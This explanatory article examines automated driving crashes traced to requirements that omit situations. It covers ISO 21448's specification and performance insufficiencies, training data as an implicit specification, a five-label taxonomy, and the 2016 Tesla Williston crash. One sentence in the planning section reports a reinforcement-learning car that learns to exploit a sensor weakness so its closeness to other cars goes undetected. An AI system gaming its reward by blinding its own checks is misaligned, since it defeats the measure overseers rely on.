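# Automated driving incidents traced to situations absent from system requirements

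## What does it mean for a situation to be missing from a driving system's requirements?

Automated driving means that software steers, brakes and accelerates a road vehicle for all or part of a trip. Carmakers have sold partial versions since the mid-2010s, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. Waymo (2026), an American robotaxi company, reports more than 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving. Engineers develop these systems against requirements, which state what a system must do and under what conditions. When a car encounters a situation that its requirements do not cover, nobody has chosen how it will behave. Several well-known crashes seem to fit this description, and some software safety researchers suggest that such omissions cause most failures in systems that learn their behavior from data.

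### Two kinds of product and one chain of software

Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises and stays ready to take over. An automated driving system, such as the one in a driverless taxi, does all the driving within stated conditions, with no human watching the road.

Under driver assistance, an attentive human can brake for an obstacle that the software has no provision for. A driverless car has no such human, so its makers give it a fallback, usually a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state that the vehicle seeks when it cannot or should not continue. The car may also use remote assistance, which is advice or information from a distant human who does not drive it. Stopping is sometimes the wrong response. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites robotaxis in San Francisco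 that stopped to avoid the risk of a crash and obstructed emergency crews as a result.

In both products, the software is a chain of four stages. Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead, close to a parked van. Perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, including the positions and speeds of the cyclist and the van. Prediction estimates what each road user will do next, for instance that the cyclist will move out to pass the van. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car, and control converts these into steering angles and brake pressure.

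Much of this chain now consists of learned components, which are software whose behavior comes from training on data, so the data partly replace written requirements. ASAM's *A Blueprint for New ADAS/AD Test Strategies* locates machine learning in perception, in behavior prediction and, to varying degrees, in planning. Control is more often conventionally engineered and is also the easiest link to specify. According to *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021), even a learned controller usually has a goal that engineers can state in precise mathematical form, while a perception module does not.

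More of the software in self-driving cars is now learned rather than written by hand. In older systems, programmers chose which attributes of an object to pass from one part of the software to the next. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes Waymo's move to a model that learns its own representation of each object, so even what matters about a nearby truck is no longer written down. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a single large model underlies the driving software, the simulator that helps train it and the "critic" that grades it. *Waymo AI*, a personal write-up of that post, adds that the onboard driving model goes through a separate safety validator, which is presumably not learned. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) had proposed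 a similar split between complex driving functions and simpler safety functions. A hand-written check can enforce rules, but only in situations that someone wrote rules for.

Some developers go further and train one network to map sensor input directly to steering commands, which is called end-to-end learning. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, observed that such a system has no separate components in the usual sense. There is no pedestrian detector to which an engineer could attach a requirement about pedestrians, and any internal structure that resembles one can change arbitrarily after retraining. They advised against encouraging the method in safety standards. The industry has since moved toward it, and Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe a transition to systems that join perception, prediction and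 planning in a single trainable framework.

### Written requirements and where they stop

To be useful, a requirement must be something an engineer can check. "The car shall not hit pedestrians" is too general to build from, so engineers break it down into requirements for how far away the perception system must detect a person, how often it may miss one, and how soon the brakes must act. ISO 26262, the international standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, relies on this practice. Salay and colleagues explain that the standard assumes someone has fully specified each component's behavior, so that an assessor can trace the finished software back to the hazards it is supposed to prevent.

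Nobody can write requirements for every road on earth, so makers declare an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work. A shuttle restricted to a campus at 15 miles per hour needs no rule for merging onto a freeway. This shortens the list of requirements, but it helps only if something keeps the vehicle inside the domain. Koopman and Widen note that engineers have traditionally left this to human operators, such as pilots who are supposed to avoid extreme weather. A driverless vehicle has to stay inside its domain on its own, and respond safely when conditions change mid-trip and put it outside with little notice. A limit is unenforced if the maker has stated it but the system remains usable beyond it.

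A car can also do harm inside its domain while every part works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this kind of harm and recognizes two sources of it, incomplete requirements and technical limits. It calls the first an "insufficiency of specification" or, more plainly, a specification gap. A specification gap exists when the requirements omit a situation, or omit or misstate the right response to it. A situation is missing if, for example, the developers never considered horse-drawn carriages. A response is missing if the car recognizes a lowered barrier at a railway crossing and waits, but has no provision for a barrier that is stuck and never rises. If the developers required the car to brake for cyclists and it mistakes one for a roadside sign, that is a performance failure rather than a specification gap.

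A gap in the requirements can have no effect for millions of miles until a triggering condition, a particular circumstance the car encounters, leads to dangerous behavior. Under ISO 21448, developers should search for unknown hazardous scenarios and keep reducing them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Koopman and Widen point out that this presumes developers can make the specification complete enough before the cars go on sale.

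Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed practitioners and found that they struggle to write requirements in advance and rely instead on example scenarios and the operational design domain. The practitioners also named specifying rare cases and detecting when a car has left that domain as difficulties.

### Training data as a requirement nobody wrote

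More diligence would not make perception requirements complete, because nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves out wheelchair users, and proposes "person" as closer to what the engineers meant. Salay and colleagues suggest that such functions may be "inherently unspecifiable". Driving involves many human categories, and there is evidence that rules capture them only in part and that examples are needed for the rest. On this view, developers use machine learning because the specification could not be written, so they cannot be faulted for not writing it.

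Developers collect labeled pictures to train the perception system. The 2021 paper on highly automated vehicles calls this training data an "implicit specification" of what perception should detect. The white paper concludes that the dataset is part of the system's specification and should meet the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency as any written part.

A small example shows what an omission does. Take a detector whose training images show vehicles only from behind, which is how a forward camera on a highway mostly sees them. The written requirement is "detect vehicles". Training adjusts the network's internal parameters, θ, so as to make its average error on n labeled images as small as possible:

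minimize (1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is an image, y_i its correct label, f_θ(x_i) the network's output, and L a penalty that grows with the discrepancy between them. Every term in the sum concerns a rear view. Suppose two networks do equally well on all n images, but one also detects a truck standing sideways across the lane, while the other mistakes the truck's side for background. The sum is the same for both, so the training objective does not favor the safer one. A test set from the same recordings would not distinguish them either, and both could pass with a score of 99 percent.

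Whether a given network detects the sideways truck depends on incidental matters such as its architecture and the random numbers it started from. It may well detect the truck, since networks often generalize beyond their examples, but nothing in its development required it to. If it didn't, a resulting collision would count as a performance failure if the two written words are taken as the requirement, and as a specification gap if the collection of images is.

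Salay and colleagues write that a training set used in place of a specification is "necessarily incomplete". They add that even a representative set may contain too few of the dangerous cases, which tend to be rare.

Planning can also have gaps. When a planner learns from recorded human driving, the recordings show what drivers do in ordinary traffic but very little of what to do just after a collision, so they are likely to leave out how the car should respond. Where developers use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, the reward serves as the requirement. Salay and colleagues give the example of a car that is penalized for driving too close to others and learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer detect how close it is.

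Developers can put part of this in writing. Salay and colleagues recommend explicit requirements for the data, measures of how well the data cover them, and partial rules where possible, such as discarding pedestrian detections that are nine feet tall. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) follows much of this advice for an emergency braking system that recognizes pedestrians. Its data requirements exclude images from outside the operational design domain, such as heavy snowfall, and require every sample with pedestrians to contain exactly one. A reader can therefore see that the detector was not trained on groups of people. If the image collection were undocumented, developers might discover this omission only on the road. Written data requirements make gaps easier to find, but developers still have to think of a situation, such as snow, before they can address it in the requirements.

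### Where the claim comes from

The idea that specification gaps dominate in learned driving systems combines this argument about data with an older one about ordinary software, whose best-known advocate has been Nancy Leveson of MIT. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, a paper from around the end of the 1990s, she wrote that in almost all software-related accidents, the software meets its specification but the specification is wrong. She distinguished three flaws: the specified behavior is unsafe for the system as a whole, the requirements omit some behavior needed for safety, or the software does something beyond what the requirements describe.

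Leveson's cases come from aircraft. An F-16's computer raised the landing gear on a test pilot's command while the plane stood on the runway, because nobody had required a check for weight on the wheels. An F-18 was lost after it got into an attitude that its software had no provision for. A weapons management system kept a plane balanced by releasing bombs and empty fuel tanks evenly, and it kept doing so when the plane was upside down, so a released load dented the wing and rolled off. These examples fit her thesis, but they are a selection, and her "almost all" is an expert's judgment that the paper doesn't support with a count.

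In a 1993 study, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined software errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She selected those with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 87 for Voyager and 122 for Galileo, and traced each from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to weaknesses in the development process. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a digest of the study with the same title, gives the main results. In about half of the errors (52 percent for Voyager, 47 percent for Galileo), a function was present but behaved incorrectly. The leading cause of these errors, and of omitted operations and wrong limit values, was a failure to recognize or understand the requirements. Missing requirements figured in nearly half of the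 safety-related errors of that type.

The "nearly half" figure is a share of only a subset of the errors that were caught before they could do any damage. The number has grown as people have repeated it. In *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software*, Johnson and Holloway quote a colleague who attributed over 90 percent of safety-critical failures to requirements errors, based on a study from the same laboratory that, in his words, "has become folklore". Lutz's later paper with Mikulski, *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, reports a more modest finding, that engineers on complex systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment.

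The third source is a review of 34 incidents in which control systems failed, published by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *Out of control* (2003) is the current edition, and its incident analysis has not changed since 1995. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44 percent of the incidents (15 of 34), the largest category but not a majority. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20 percent, design and implementation for 15 percent, operation and maintenance for another 15 percent, and installation and commissioning for 6 percent. HSE chose the incidents to raise awareness of preventable defects, so these percentages are poor estimates of how common each cause is among control system failures in general.

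Johnson and Holloway doubt that the share of problems attributed to requirements means much. They cite an analysis of more than 16,000 bug reports from US government projects that put requirements problems at 8 percent, and a later one of more than 1,000 reports from seven embedded-systems projects that put them at 24 percent. They ascribe the difference to the classification schemes, since the earlier analyst sorted bugs into several dozen categories and the later one into nine. They also warn of hindsight bias. After an accident, one can always say that a requirement must have been missing, because the engineers would have fixed the problem had they known of it. Their example is a Boeing 717 engine that shut down in flight after both channels of its controller failed. An unstated requirement about how to fill unused memory can be blamed, but the second channel failed because of cracked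 solder joints, and both channels used the same vulnerable resistors.

Applying this evidence to learned driving systems is an extrapolation. If hand-written software often fails because of its requirements, even though somebody tried to write them all down, then software whose requirements lie partly in a collection of images should plausibly fail that way more often. But Salay and colleagues stress that a trained model always has some error rate, even on cases its data cover. Performance failures should therefore become more common too, so requirements failures may not make up a larger share of the total.

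### The public record

Outsiders cannot repeat Lutz's analysis for robotaxis because companies rarely publish their requirements or internal error logs. Most of the public information comes from four kinds of documents written for other purposes.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates selected crashes in depth and publishes its factual findings and a probable cause. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator, can open defect investigations and require recalls. Its defect files contain crash summaries, questions to the manufacturer and the answers, often with parts blacked out. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA tends to look for a defect that it can link to a pattern of crashes or other losses. A situation missing from a system's requirements is often a single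 strange event, at least at first, so it may leave little trace in NHTSA's files.

A recall report, filed under part 573 of the federal rules, describes a safety defect, its history and its remedy. The manufacturer must submit it within five working days of deciding that a defect exists. It is often the most useful document for studying requirements because it describes what the software did and what the company changed, but it is short and written by the company whose product is at fault. Some companies have also hired outside lawyers or engineers to review a serious incident. These reviewers may see internal messages and vehicle logs that the public cannot obtain, but the company sets the terms of their access.

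Legally, a recall refers to a defect and the duty to remedy it. For software, the remedy can be an over-the-air update, with no trip to the dealer. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because their driver assistance rolled through some stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla had programmed this behavior deliberately, so the software met a specification that broke traffic law. The remedy was an update that switched the function off. A robotaxi company controls its own fleet, so it can update every car before it files the recall report.

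## How can a specification gap be told from a performance failure?

Without access to a company's requirements, a reader has to infer from the car's behavior whether one was missing, and two careful readers can disagree about the same crash. The usual terms come from ISO 21448, whose categories are easy to state but settle fewer cases than one would hope.

### The two kinds of insufficiency

ISO (2022) uses "functional insufficiency" to cover both insufficiencies of specification and performance insufficiencies. An insufficiency of specification is a "specification, possibly incomplete" that contributes to hazardous behavior when one or more triggering conditions activate it. A triggering condition is a "specific condition of a scenario". A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to hazardous behavior in the same way.

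Two of the standard's examples involve road signs. If the car cannot process an uncommon sign because the specification omits it, the specification is insufficient. If emergency braking software mistakes a sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway, the software's performance is insufficient, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake.

Both definitions also cover a failure to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse that makes a hazard harder to control. One example is a driver falling asleep while supervising driver assistance. If the car then steers wrongly and its monitoring camera doesn't detect the sleeping driver, ISO counts two functional insufficiencies, each with its own triggering condition.

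Inside the car, a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one component, which produces a bad output, such as a scene description with a pedestrian missing. That output, alone or together with others, causes the vehicle to behave hazardously. Harm follows only if there is also something to hit and nobody regains control in time.

ISO 26262 covers hardware faults and coding errors, such as a brake valve that sticks or a programmer entering feet where the design calls for meters. In both cases the car departs from its design. Koopman and Widen point out the standard's implicit assumption that a system will be safe if it carries out its design perfectly.

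The division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is partly a matter of convenience. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but separates the two because they require different countermeasures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes this separation because engineers must spend extra effort keeping two sets of analyses consistent.

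The distinction matters in practice. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, sorted more than 2,500 disengagements (occasions when a test vehicle left automated mode) from California's 2021 reports. Insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did. The study counted a fault only where a company clearly reported one, so the true ratio may be lower.

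The standard's definitions of triggering condition and both insufficiencies also depend on a term it never defines, "hazardous behavior", as Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. They define the term by starting from harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and hazardous behavior is behavior that can lead to a hazard.

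They also observe that the standard defines "intended functionality" as the specified functionality, a problem that is harder to fix. What society demands, what the engineers meant and what they wrote down can all differ, and the standard's term covers only what they wrote down.

### The level of description

The requirement "Do not hit people" covers every situation a car could meet. If that is the whole specification, it has no gaps, and every collision with a person is a performance failure.

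At the level of a single component the reverse happens, and any performance failure can be relabeled a specification gap. Suppose a detector whose written requirement was "detect pedestrians" misses a man carrying a surfboard at dusk. One can always say that nobody required it to handle surfboards at dusk. The same argument applies to every other miss, so no performance failures would be left. Johnson and Holloway raised this hindsight problem about requirements in general. ISO does little to prevent it, because a note extends "specification" to requirements that engineers derive later, when analyzing the system or its parts.

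Published examples show how easily the same problem can be classified either way. ISO lists the limited perception range of a sensor as a performance insufficiency. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) lists a detection range that engineers chose badly for the operational design domain as an insufficiency of specification. Both descriptions could fit the same car with the same short-range detector, depending on whether the problem is attributed to the detector or to whoever selected it.

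The standard recommends connecting the levels by breaking down a quantitative risk target for the vehicle into targets for its components, but according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, it is vague about how. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method is to start from a hazardous behavior, such as an interruption in braking for a stopped vehicle, and work backward to the component errors that would be enough to cause it. Timing matters because a car can make up for one missed detection by braking harder afterward, but not for a long run of them.

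Some arithmetic shows what can go wrong. A car traveling at v = 30 meters per second (67 mph) and braking at a = 6 meters per second squared needs

v² / 2a = 900 / 12 = 75 meters

to stop. If its detector can see an obstacle from 100 meters away, the car has 25 meters to spare, which it covers in 0.83 seconds. A camera taking ten images a second provides about eight images in that time. Now suppose the written requirement is that the detector find obstacles in 95 percent of images. Eight misses in a row on one obstacle are compatible with that figure, and they are likelier than they sound, since consecutive images look much alike. The detector can therefore meet its requirement while the car hits the obstacle. Seen from the detector, the requirement was inadequate because it didn't limit runs of misses. Seen from the vehicle, the car was supposed to brake and failed to.

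Test results for a component have the same limitation. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) treats the result for a lidar detector as a finding about the detector only, because tracking, sensor fusion and planning lie between the detector and any hazardous behavior.

The distinction is also harder to draw for the later stages of the software, prediction and planning. Engineers can check perception against what was actually on the road, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that prediction and planning have no such ground truth. A prediction should reflect the range of plausible futures, and one can judge a plan only by its quality or against a desired policy. Without such a policy, it is hard to say what a planner failed to do, so bad plans tend to count as specification gaps almost by default.

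An analyst can choose a level of detail for requirements before looking at the incident and then keep to it, though no single level is the correct one. The most useful level for incident reports is the vehicle's behavior toward a kind of object, event or place, such as "brake for or steer around cargo on the road." Each kind should be as broad as possible while the same response is still right for everything in it. Sofas, mattresses and ladders can be one kind, but a person lying in the road needs a separate one.

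### Four questions and five labels

Once hardware faults and coding errors have been set aside, four questions separate most of the remaining cases.

1. Did a requirement or design assumption cover the situation?
2. Would flawless execution of the design have prevented the harm?
3. Did the training and test data include such cases?
4. Did the remedy add a category or rule, or only improve accuracy?

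The question about flawless execution matters most. If people would still have been hurt had every sensor and network done exactly what its designers wanted, poor performance does not explain the harm. The question about coverage includes assumptions because engineers often rule out a situation without writing a requirement about it, for example by assuming that freeway traffic only moves forward.

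Data are most useful when the written requirement is too general to show whether a situation was covered, as "detect vehicles" was in the earlier example of the sideways truck. If the dataset contains no such cases, that suggests a specification gap, while many such cases suggest a performance failure. A few cases are weak evidence either way, and companies seldom publish the number.

The remedy is often the only publicly recorded evidence of which kind of failure occurred, and it is also the weakest. Companies fix what they can fix quickly, and a new rule may compensate for poor perception. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, give an example from design work. They analyzed software that plans a car's path on German freeways and found that snow or ice could leave it with no feasible path. They partly addressed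 this by excluding temperatures below 4 °C, which added a rule even though the shortfall was at least partly one of capability.

The answers lead to five labels, which refine the two categories in ISO 21448 for the incidents in the following sections. The standard itself doesn't contain these labels.

| Label | Was the situation covered? | Would flawless execution have helped? | Typical data | Typical remedy |
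|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing situation | No | No | Few or no cases | A new category of object, event or place |
| Missing response | Yes, but without an adequate behavior | No | May hold many cases | A new rule or maneuver |
| Unresolved priority | Yes, by two behaviors that conflict | No, because the ranking is wrong | Varies | A new ranking |
| Unenforced limit | Yes, as something the system cannot handle | No, because the design relies on someone to respect the limit | Often left out on purpose | A barrier to use beyond the limit |
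| Performance failure | Yes | Yes | Usually holds such cases | More data, better sensors or retraining |

Missing situations and missing responses are both specification gaps. Whether an unresolved priority is also a gap depends on what a specification has to contain. ISO allows a scenario to include values, such as putting pedestrian safety above avoiding monetary damage, which suggests that the ranking belongs in the specification and that a wrong ranking is a gap. But one can also argue that engineers specified both behaviors and made a poor trade-off, which is a different mistake from overlooking something. Reporting these cases separately lets readers count them as gaps or not. If the documents contained the right ranking and the software didn't follow it, the case is a performance failure or a coding error.

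Unenforced limits need their own label because the ISO standard makes the user partly responsible for them. It classes switching a system on outside its stated domain as "direct misuse", whether or not the car could have prevented it, and treats such misuse as a possible triggering condition. This fits driverless cars poorly because, as Koopman and Widen note, such cars have to keep themselves inside their domain. For driver assistance, responsibility is open to dispute, and the separate label does not settle it.

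### A sofa falls from a truck

An invented case shows how the labels depend on facts that a crash summary might omit. A car with its automation engaged is following a pickup truck on a freeway. A sofa slides off the truck into the lane, and the car hits it, injuring an occupant. The car is driverless in every version of the case except one, where it has driver assistance.

Suppose first that the developers had listed vehicles, people, animals and small debris, and had assumed that cargo moves with the truck carrying it. Nobody considered that cargo could come loose, so the software treats the sofa as part of the truck until it is too late to brake. This is a specification gap, because executing the design flawlessly would not have helped, the training data contain no falling objects, and the company's remedy is to add a category for detached cargo.

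Suppose the developers now include fallen cargo in both their requirements and their data. The car recognizes the sofa at once, but the design's only response is to brake in the lane, and the car is too close to stop in time, even though the shoulder is empty. The fix is to add a maneuver onto the shoulder, so the failure is now classified as a missing response. Conrad and Schildbach found a similar gap in their own planner, which could not avoid an obstacle by using the shoulder or driving between two lanes.

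If the planner already had the shoulder maneuver but gave higher priority to a rule against crossing the solid edge line, the failure is labeled unresolved priority. In Conrad and Schildbach's revised design, a backup planner takes over when the main planner finds no feasible path, for instance after an object falls from a truck. The backup plans without the traffic-rule and comfort constraints, which in effect specifies which requirements give way in an emergency.

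A limit may be stated but not enforced. For example, a manual might restrict driver assistance to 50 mph because the system cannot react to stationary objects at higher speeds. If the car still lets a driver switch the system on at 67 mph, the remedy is a speed cap.

In the last version, the requirements call for braking for fallen cargo, the gap is long enough, and the data contain hundreds of sofas and mattresses in all kinds of light, but the network still classifies this gray sofa as a shadow. This is a performance failure because flawless execution would have prevented the crash. The company retrains the network without adding any category. The classification holds even if the detector met a component requirement like the 95 percent figure above, because the analyst has chosen to judge failures by the vehicle's behavior.

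Several of these facts can hold at once. The detector may have been slow to recognize the sofa, and the design may also have lacked the shoulder maneuver. If correcting either would have prevented the injury, the incident gets both labels. Putze and colleagues work through a similar case, in which plates of ice fall from a truck. The car cannot properly observe the load ahead, so it keeps too short a distance, which is a performance insufficiency. Its specification also prescribes an inadequate evasive maneuver. They bound the probability of a harm H by adding up every known path to it:

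P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B|T) · P(E|B,T) · P(H|E,B,T)

Here T is a triggering condition, B is a hazardous behavior, and E is a hazardous event, in which a hazard occurs in a scene where it can cause harm. Each term multiplies the chance of encountering the trigger by the chances of the steps that follow it. Being struck by the ice appears in two terms, one for each insufficiency. The sum is an upper bound because one crash can follow both paths and be counted twice. For the same reason, any tally can contain more labels than incidents.

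### Other classifications and agreement between analysts

The terms "specification gap" and "performance failure" describe causes, but published taxonomies mostly classify by something else. Fu and colleagues watched about ten hours of road-test video, covering nine brands, and compared the street with what the car's display showed. They used this comparison and the California reports to define 16 types of faulty output in four groups: the model of the surroundings, traffic rules, the planned motion and the operational design domain. They judged outputs against ground truth, traffic rules or human intuition.

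The scheme sorts failures by output because finding a root cause requires detailed knowledge of the hardware and software, which outsiders lack. It is easier to apply to a video than the five labels, but it doesn't separate specification gaps from performance failures. For example, a sofa that the display fails to show is a "missed object" whether the developers overlooked sofas or trained the system on hundreds of them.

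Conrad and Schildbach knew the design of their planner completely. They listed 14 insufficiencies and 40 triggering conditions, and paired many of the conditions with insufficiencies. One condition can activate more than one insufficiency. For example, an object dropping from a truck may leave the planner without enough time to compute a path, or with no feasible path.

*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) sorts causes into human factors, the vehicle's system and the environment. An analyst using this scheme might classify the sofa as an environmental cause, but in ISO's terms the sofa is the triggering condition and the insufficiency is in the car.

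Studies of how well independent analysts agree give mixed results, and none of those described here tested whether analysts agree on what is a specification gap and what is a performance failure. The closest, *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026), used AI agents to propose causes for 12 incidents involving driverless mining trucks. Two human experts compared the three top-ranked explanations for each incident with the known fix. One expert accepted an explanation in 4 incidents and the other in 9, so they disagreed on at least 5 of the 12 even though both knew the fix.

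Reviewers also seem to agree less about how a failure came about than about what happened. In *ATBench* (2026), a collection of runs by AI agents, annotators labeled 50 unsafe runs. Two of the annotators matched the final label for the resulting harm in 88 and 80 percent of cases, but matched the label for the failure mode in only 70 and 60 percent. Ordinary crashes are not much easier to classify. In *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives using Machine Learning* (2025), the two experts who agreed most often classified the same crash descriptions the same way 74 percent of the time.

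*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement on 20 AI incidents between the scheme's author and an engineer who had not seen the author's labels. A Waymo case fell on the border between two classes, and both raters chose the class that matched its named cause, a gap in the evaluation data. This suggests that raters can reach agreement by following the cause given in the source. For recall reports, that would mean adopting the manufacturer's account of its own defect. The five labels have not been tested this way. When the record leaves two labels possible, it is better to give both and state the missing fact that would decide between them.

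## Why did Tesla's driver assistance hit crossing trailers?

In 2016 and 2019, a Tesla running on Autopilot drove under the side of a tractor-trailer crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot is a driver assistance system that combines cruise control, which maintains distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Two federal agencies studied the 2016 crash and agreed on nearly all the facts of the crash but disagreed about whether anything was wrong with the car.

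### Williston, May 2016

US-27A near Williston is a four-lane highway with a median, a 65 mph speed limit and ordinary intersections. On a clear afternoon, a Model S was heading east when an oncoming truck turned left across its lanes. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car hit the side of the truck's trailer at 74 mph and went underneath, shearing off the car's roof.

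Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, and once went nearly six minutes without detecting them. It displayed a written reminder seven times and followed it with a chime six times, but he always touched the wheel before the louder chime that would have come next. His last action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before impact.

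The Tesla driver had time to react. The NTSB calculated that he and the truck driver could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, and the reconstruction in NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) found that the truck was in view for at least seven. At 74 mph, a car travels about 230 meters in seven seconds. Braking at 6 meters per second squared, the rate assumed earlier for the detector example, it stops from that speed in roughly 90 meters.

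The car did not react either. Its log contained no sign that the software had identified the truck as a moving hazard or a stationary object. The collision warning and automatic emergency brakes were both switched on, but neither activated.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed, because it let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

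Tesla's first public explanation, in mid-2016, was that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed a white trailer against a bright sky. If so, the crash was a performance failure, with the sky as its triggering condition. The investigators did not adopt this account. The NTSB noted that the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness who had been driving behind the truck said glare was not a problem. This evidence doesn't refute Tesla's explanation, since a white panel can blend into a bright sky wherever the sun is. But the agencies found that Tesla had not designed the car to recognize a crossing truck, so their explanation does not depend on the light.

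### Why the side of a trailer was not a target

Carmakers developed automatic emergency braking to prevent rear-end collisions. In 2007 an industry group began an NHTSA-sponsored project to work out how to test it. The final report in 2011 validated the technology for avoiding collisions with a vehicle ahead in the same lane. The engineers had also tested it with crossing vehicles, but no configuration responded to them reliably. A crossing vehicle is in the sensors' view only briefly before impact, and a system sensitive enough to brake for it is also more likely to brake when there is no hazard.

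NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers, and none said that their emergency braking was designed to handle crossing vehicles, even by 2016. On a test track, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed or turned across its path.

The Model S was similar to the imaginary rear-view detector described earlier. Its camera used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, which classified targets using a large dataset of images showing the rears of vehicles. NHTSA concluded that the side of a tractor-trailer would not count as a "true" target in that dataset.

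A detector of this kind scores parts of the image by how closely they resemble what it was trained to find, rather than checking whether something solid is in the way. The back of a car is compact and roughly square, with a lamp on each side and tires and a dark shadow underneath. The middle of a trailer's side is a wide blank panel with daylight and road visible below it. Such a panel may score no higher than an overhead sign, which the software has to ignore for the car to be drivable.

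Radar had a similar limitation. It measures how fast an object is approaching, and a trailer driving straight across the road barely moves along it. The trailer's measured approach speed is therefore about the car's own speed, as it would be for a bridge. According to NHTSA, the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla.

There was still one way the trailer might have triggered the brakes. With cruise control on, the NTSB explained, the car could brake for an object that the camera was unable to classify, but only if the camera and the radar both detected it. Some invented numbers show what this condition does. Suppose each sensor detects the rear of a car 99 percent of the time and the side of a trailer 30 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The chance that both detect it is then

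rear of a car: 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98

side of a trailer: 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

Requiring both sensors to agree makes false alarms much rarer. If each sensor independently raises a false alarm in one of every thousand images, both do so in the same image only once in a million. The requirement has almost no effect on detecting the vehicles the engineers had in mind, but it removes most of the remaining protection against hitting vehicles they hadn't considered.

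False alarms matter because a car that brakes hard on an empty freeway can be hit from behind. Teslas also braked falsely, and NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2022. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency closed the case in July 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard. This suggests designers could have accepted somewhat more false braking than they thought they could, though mild slowdowns are not the same as emergency stops.

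### Designed capability and permitted use

NHTSA closed its first Autopilot inquiry in January 2017, having found no defect and no incident in which the systems "did not perform as designed." Like other cars in the industry, the Tesla was not expected to be able to brake for a crossing truck. The agency judged the car against its design, and the finding is hard to fault by that standard.

US law can treat a risk from reasonably foreseeable misuse as a safety defect, so NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered. The agency learned that Tesla's engineers had thought about drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or used Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and it judged that Tesla's safeguards dealt with any unreasonable risk. It also reported that crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40 percent per mile after cars received Autosteer. But that comparison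 covers all miles before and after installation, including those driven by hand, so it is weak evidence about what happens when Autosteer is on.

Tesla stated in its manual that the driver is responsible for supervising the system. Each time a driver switched on Autosteer, the car displayed a message with instructions to keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. An attentive driver would very probably have avoided the trailer at Williston.

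Like NHTSA, the NTSB started from the fact that the system was never meant to detect crossing traffic, but it drew nearly the opposite conclusion. It reasoned that the maker could confine the system to roads without crossing traffic by making the car refuse to engage it anywhere else. Tesla's cars already had the information to do this. They identified the type of road from satellite positioning and map data, but the software used the result to set speed limits, not to block the system. On US-27A, the system would have let the driver set a speed of 90 mph.

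The NTSB also did not accept that telling drivers to supervise the system makes them do it. It cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation that rarely needs them, and it found that steering wheel torque is a poor measure of attention because a driver can touch the wheel without looking up. Christopher Hart, a board member, added in a concurring statement that few owners read the manual. The agency recommended that manufacturers limit the use of driver assistance to the conditions it was designed for.

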